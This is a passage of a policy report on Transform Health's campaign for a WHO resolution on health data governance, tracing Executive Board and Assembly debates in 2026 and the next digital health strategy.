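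Zambia has launched a Health Data Governance Framework, a government policy rather than a statute, which covers privacy, security and confidentiality. It has also appointed a data protection commissioner. PATH, a founding partner of the coalition, describes the framework in an account of its work on data privacy with African governments. PATH could have brought the Principles to Zambia, but its involvement alone doesn't prove that it did, since it also advises governments independently of the coalition.

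In 2025 Mexico had no comprehensive law on digital healthcare, but Congress was debating proposals on electronic clinical records, artificial intelligence and cybersecurity, according to Chambers' legal guide *Digital Healthcare 2025* (2025). By its own assessment in Transform Health's *Why data governance and interoperability are foundational to digital health transformation*, the national coalition bases its work on the Principles and has helped to put data governance "at the center of the public agenda". The assessment doesn't connect any of the proposals in Congress to the Principles or the Model Law.

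## The campaign for a World Health Assembly resolution

Transform Health's legislative work can change the rules in one country or region at a time. To get a global standard, the coalition has asked governments since 2022 to adopt a World Health Assembly resolution on health data governance. Such a resolution would normally have no legal force, but it would give WHO a mandate to work on the subject, and health ministries could cite it when asking their governments for a new law or more money.

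### How a resolution is made

Only governments can take the formal steps towards a resolution. A member state proposes a subject for the Executive Board's agenda and explains it in a memorandum. The Board's officers and WHO's Director-General then recommend what the Board should discuss, and may merge proposals into one item. Governments that want a resolution write a draft, negotiate the wording with others and put it to the Board, which can recommend it to the Assembly. The Assembly makes the final decision in May.

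The Assembly's first resolution on stroke took this route in 2026. The draft, WHO's *Reducing the burden of stroke* (2026), is dated 3 February and lists Chile, Egypt, Georgia, Palestine, Paraguay and Tunisia as sponsors. The Assembly approved the resolution less than four months later.

A coalition can write a draft, brief delegates and hold side events, which are meetings held around the Assembly but outside its formal business. It still needs at least one government to sponsor the text and enough others to accept it.

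### What the coalition wants it to contain

Transform Health set out its request in *A critical moment for global action on health data governance*, published for the Board's meeting in February 2026. The coalition wants a shared standard listing the essential provisions of a national health data law, so that countries' laws are compatible. It also wants protocols for sharing data across borders. These might specify, for example, what safeguards a laboratory needs before another country sends it patient records during an outbreak. Governments would report regularly to the Assembly on their progress, and civil society would help write and monitor the rules.

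The request has become less specific about the Principles. In 2022 the coalition wanted governments to mandate WHO to develop a framework "underpinned by" them, according to Transform Health. By 2026 it wanted a standard that drew on national experience and "existing resources", which could include the Model Law, and it asked WHO only to "recognise" the Principles. Governments that never endorsed the Principles could accept the newer request more easily, but it leaves open how much of the Principles' content, such as collective consent, would remain in a negotiated standard.

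### Whether the world needs one framework

Germany's health and development ministries sponsored a debate on this question, called a Catalyst Dialogue, to inform the government's position. The German development agency GIZ published an account of the debate, *A new global framework on health data governance?*, on behalf of the two ministries in October 2023. Three of the four participants favoured a global framework. Two of the four were involved in Transform Health, including its president, Christoph Benn, so the majority is weak evidence of wider opinion.

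Christian Möhlen, a former head of legal affairs at the digital health company Kry, made the commercial case, arguing that a small company can't afford certification under 200 different sets of rules and that the biggest companies therefore end up in control. Benn said that even mid-sized countries such as Germany struggle to compete in AI for health unless they pool data and money with others.

Frances Baaba da-Costa Vroom, president of the Pan African Health Informatics Association, thought a framework could also change the balance of power between donors and the countries they fund. One participant gave an example from Ghana, where a foreign company hosted and managed national data from outbreak software that Germany had promoted, though Ghana hosts and manages its main district health information system itself. The participant said local leaders may not have grasped early enough how much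 such arrangements matter.

Alexandrine Pirlot de Corbion of the campaign group Privacy International opposed a new framework, arguing that human rights law and national privacy laws already contain everything in the Principles and that governments should apply those laws first. Pirlot de Corbion also argued that negotiations might weaken existing safeguards by producing a treaty that contained only what every government could accept.

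A weak text seems to pose a real but limited danger. A non-binding resolution can't repeal a stricter national law, and governments could word the standard as a minimum. Countries that have yet to write a law are most at risk, because a ministry could copy a weak standard and consider that enough.

The objection about implementation is harder to answer. Six years after the OECD adopted its 2016 recommendation on health data, many governments were still working to implement it, and a resolution would face the same problem in many more countries. It would help Möhlen's small company only if most of those countries then passed matching laws. A global framework would be most useful to countries with no health data law, and for sharing data across borders, which no country can arrange alone. It would probably achieve little without regular reporting.

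Clemens Gros, who moderated the debate and wrote the paper, listed suggestions for German policymakers, including championing a rights-based approach internationally and helping partner countries with their laws. He did not suggest sponsoring a resolution.

### From the first side event to the agenda

The coalition held its first side event on the subject at the Assembly in May 2022, a month after it launched the Principles. Government representatives from Nigeria, Tanzania, Kenya and France responded to the speakers, and WHO gave the closing remarks. Cameroon publicly committed to supporting a resolution.

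The coalition also promoted a draft resolution among governments that year. More than 150 organisations signed its letter asking WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, and the chair of the Board for a discussion at the Assembly in May 2023. The subject reached the Assembly's agenda three years later, in 2026.

Side events followed at the next three Assemblies. In January 2024 the coalition and PATH asked the Board for a resolution that would serve as a benchmark and for agreement on "minimum components" of health data rules. Digital Square published their joint statement in *PATH and Transform Health call for strengthening health data governance*.

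In 2025 the Assembly extended WHO's global strategy on digital health, which was due to end that year, to 2027. It also asked the Director-General to draft a new strategy for 2028–2033, for consideration in May 2027. The coalition could now also seek government commitments on health data through the new strategy. But delegates who didn't want a separate resolution could argue for waiting, on the grounds that the strategy would cover the matter.

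Before the Board met in February 2026, leaders of global health organisations published an open letter calling for a framework and a resolution that year. The version on the United Nations University's website, *We need concrete commitments on health data governance*, describes them as the senior leadership of 15 organisations, but the 15 signatories come from 14, because both co-presidents of the Population Council signed. The signatories include Mathilde Forslund, the coalition's chief executive, and the leaders of three of its founding partners (PATH, PharmAccess and the Partnership for Maternal, Newborn and Child Health). The International Council of Nurses and the World Medical Association probably add the most weight, since they represent the professions that would have to work under the rules.

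### The Executive Board in February 2026

On 4 February, at its 158th session (EB158), the Board discussed an item on harmonising rules and standards for health data, digital health and AI. In its background report, *Harmonization of regulatory approaches, governance and standards for data, digital health* (EB158/19, 2026), WHO asked the Board to note the report and give guidance on the next digital health strategy. WHO didn't ask whether governments wanted a framework or a resolution on health data, so delegates could answer every question without mentioning either.

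The European Union wanted WHO to take "a more active role in leading harmonization efforts". According to its published statement, *EB158*, this meant working with standards organisations such as SNOMED International, which maintains a common vocabulary for medical records. Such a vocabulary lets two hospitals' computers recognise the same diagnosis, but it doesn't determine whether one hospital may send the record to the other. The coalition wants laws to answer questions of that kind. The EU spoke for 27 member states, and several other countries aligned themselves with its statement, which didn't call for a resolution.

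Other governments cared more about who controls the data. Cameroon, speaking for the African region, called for strict ethical governance, according to Health Policy Watch's *As WHO Debates Global AI Regulation, States Clash Over ‘Data Sovereignty’*. African and other low- and middle-income countries feared that foreign companies would collect their data, train AI models on it and sell them the resulting products. Barbados rejected reliance on "donor-funded surveys" and said countries should treat health data as a "national asset" under local control.

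A global framework could help these governments if it restricted what data companies may take, but could hurt them if it mainly made data easier to move. The coalition asks for both data sovereignty and cross-border sharing, but has not yet explained in detail which should prevail when a government refuses to share.

The International Federation of Pharmaceutical Manufacturers and Associations (IFPMA), which represents the drug industry, warned against duplicating the work of other international bodies. In its *158th session of the WHO Executive Board (EB158)* (2026), IFPMA also asked WHO to consult companies and offered to contribute to the new strategy. It neither supported nor explicitly opposed a resolution, but governments that prefer to leave data rules to other institutions could use its argument about duplication.

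Transform Health called the outcome "lacklustre" in its *Reflections from the 158th WHO Executive Board meeting*. It complained of cautious statements with few commitments, and thought the Board had diluted the debate by discussing several largely unrelated items in one session. It still hoped for a resolution at the World Health Assembly in May 2026 and asked for a government to co-host an official side event there.

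### The Assembly in May 2026

By the time the 79th Assembly (WHA79) opened, the coalition had moved its target back a year. On its page for the meeting, Transform Health (2026) asked governments to commit to developing a resolution "for endorsement by Member States in May 2027". The coalition was therefore not surprised that the Assembly adopted no resolution in 2026. It had planned to judge the meeting by whether governments agreed to work towards one.

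They did not, judging by the fullest published account of the debate. That account is a briefing by the People's Health Movement (PHM, 2026), whose activists observe WHO meetings. One of the Assembly's two main committees discussed the subject on 23 May as item 12.10, together with an item on the Sustainable Development Goals.

Oman came closest to the coalition's position. Its delegate said, "We need to develop a harmonised global framework for health data", to ensure that data is of good quality, complementary and trustworthy. No other delegate quoted in the briefing asked for a global framework on health data itself, though Oman's aims were narrower than the coalition's, which include privacy and human rights. Maldives, speaking for South-East Asia, said that harmonisation must remain flexible and suit each country's priorities and level of digital development.

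Several governments wanted common rules in specific areas. Togo asked for shared standards on interoperability and benchmarks for data quality. Zambia, one of the countries where the coalition reports national engagement, wanted AI rules that were consistent worldwide but adaptable locally. China offered to cooperate on a global framework for AI in the regulation of medicines. Brazil said the next strategy should treat data, information systems and AI as connected. IFPMA spoke again, saying in its *79th session of the World Health Assembly (WHA79)* (2026) that new health technologies could benefit every stage of research and development.

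The committee then noted the report, meaning it formally took the report into account without adopting new commitments. The Assembly adopted 13 resolutions and more than 20 decisions that week, according to WHO's *Seventy-ninth World Health Assembly daily update* (2026), but none of the resolutions was on health data governance.

### Why precision medicine got a resolution

After the 2025 Assembly, some member states proposed an agenda item on precision medicine, which uses genetic and other data to match prevention and treatment to the patient. Others proposed items on the governance of data and AI, and on digital health transformation. In October 2025, the Board's officers and the Director-General merged all three proposals into the item on harmonisation. Precision medicine still got its own resolution in May 2026, but there was none on health data governance.

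The main difference was that governments had a text on precision medicine ready. The Board recommended a draft in February, and WHO had estimated that its part of the work would cost USD 2.98 million. The Assembly then took up the resolution outside item 12.10. For example, the European Society for Medical Oncology gave its statement on the text under item 12.4, on universal health coverage. The merger therefore didn't prevent a resolution on one of the three subjects, so it can't fully explain why there was none on health data governance. No government-sponsored draft existed on that subject, although the coalition had been promoting its own since 2022.

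Precision medicine was probably also easier to agree on than a general text on health data, which would raise the questions of who owns hospital records and which ministry should regulate them. A health minister can support better cancer treatment without answering those questions.

The resolution covers some of the coalition's subject matter. Governments committed to strengthening regulation and data governance for precision medicine, according to WHO's *World Health Assembly endorses resolution on precision medicine* (2026). WHO will map existing guidance and then write a global strategy if the mapping shows a need for one, according to its *Member States establish joint process to support reforms of global health architecture*. In the same week the Assembly approved a resolution on reading medical scans remotely, which stresses data protection, and another on monitoring the safety of medicines,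 which stresses data governance.

Governments thus seem willing to accept data rules when they are part of a specific medical programme. Such rules help patients in those programmes, but they could add to the fragmentation that the coalition wants to end, with different expectations for genomes and scans.

### Who put the subject on the agenda

The coalition had campaigned for years to get health data governance onto the agenda and welcomed its arrival as "long overdue", but it is harder to show that the campaign put it there. In EB158/19, WHO traces the item to the three proposals from member states and says that the officers thought them timely because AI was developing quickly. The document doesn't name the states or mention Transform Health.

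WHO also relies on its own texts. It twice cites the WHO Data Principles, which it wrote for its own handling of data and now also recommends as a guide for countries. It lists "health data governance principles and policies" among its products without mentioning the coalition's Principles. Because WHO already has its own principles, it has less need to adopt the coalition's, and it may be a competitor on this point as well as an ally.

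Some evidence does favour the coalition. One of the three proposals dealt with the governance of data and AI, which is close to what the coalition had asked for. Cameroon had endorsed the Principles and promised to support a resolution, and it later spoke for the African region at the Board. Health Policy Watch's report of that speech mentions no call for a resolution, but Cameroon was speaking for many governments and may still have supported one privately.

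The coalition has urged WHO to support "Member States' calls for a global resolution" without naming the states. Cameroon's promise in 2022 is the clearest public backing from a government, and Oman's statement in 2026 is the next clearest. Nothing in the published record links Oman's position to the coalition. Officials from Nigeria, Tanzania, Kenya and France spoke at the first side event, but they did not necessarily support the coalition's demands.

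The rapid spread of AI would probably have brought data onto WHO's agenda by 2026 without any campaign. Transform Health may have made the subject more familiar to delegates and influenced how some of them described it, but the evidence doesn't show that it caused the item. The memoranda behind the three proposals could clarify much of its role. The case for its influence would be much stronger if the memorandum on data and AI came from a government that had worked with the coalition, or used wording from the coalition's draft resolution.

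### The 2028–2033 strategy and the new target

WHO consulted governments and others on the next digital health strategy between December 2025 and June 2026. The process included an April webinar for companies, civil society, researchers and other groups, where speakers could request three to five minutes to speak. WHO's *Shaping the next Global Strategy on Digital Health (2028–2033)* (2026) describes this as a step towards "Draft Zero", the first version of the text.

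In its recommendations for the strategy, Transform Health sought support for a global framework covering both health data and AI. It also wanted dedicated budget lines for digital health, regular government reports to the Assembly and a formal role for "shadow reports", in which civil society groups give their own account of progress. Before the 2026 Assembly, it had argued that a strategy could not replace a resolution because health data governance needed its own framework and political commitment.

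The Executive Board will next meet from 25 January to 2 February 2027 and is due to consider the draft strategy before it goes to the Assembly in May. The draft agenda of June 2026 listed the strategy but no separate item on health data governance. Without one, the coalition's target is harder to reach, but governments could still attach a resolution to the strategy item, much as they dealt with precision medicine under universal health coverage.

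Governments could instead use the strategy to ask WHO to develop a framework by a fixed date. This looks more achievable by May 2027 because they wouldn't first have to agree on the content of national laws. It would also give the coalition much of what it originally sought in 2022, when it asked for a mandate for WHO to lead the work. A general sentence on the importance of good data governance would add little to what governments said in both debates in 2026. In January, the most useful sign of progress towards a separate resolution would be a draft with named government sponsors. Without one, governments would have less than four months to write and negotiate a text before the Assembly.
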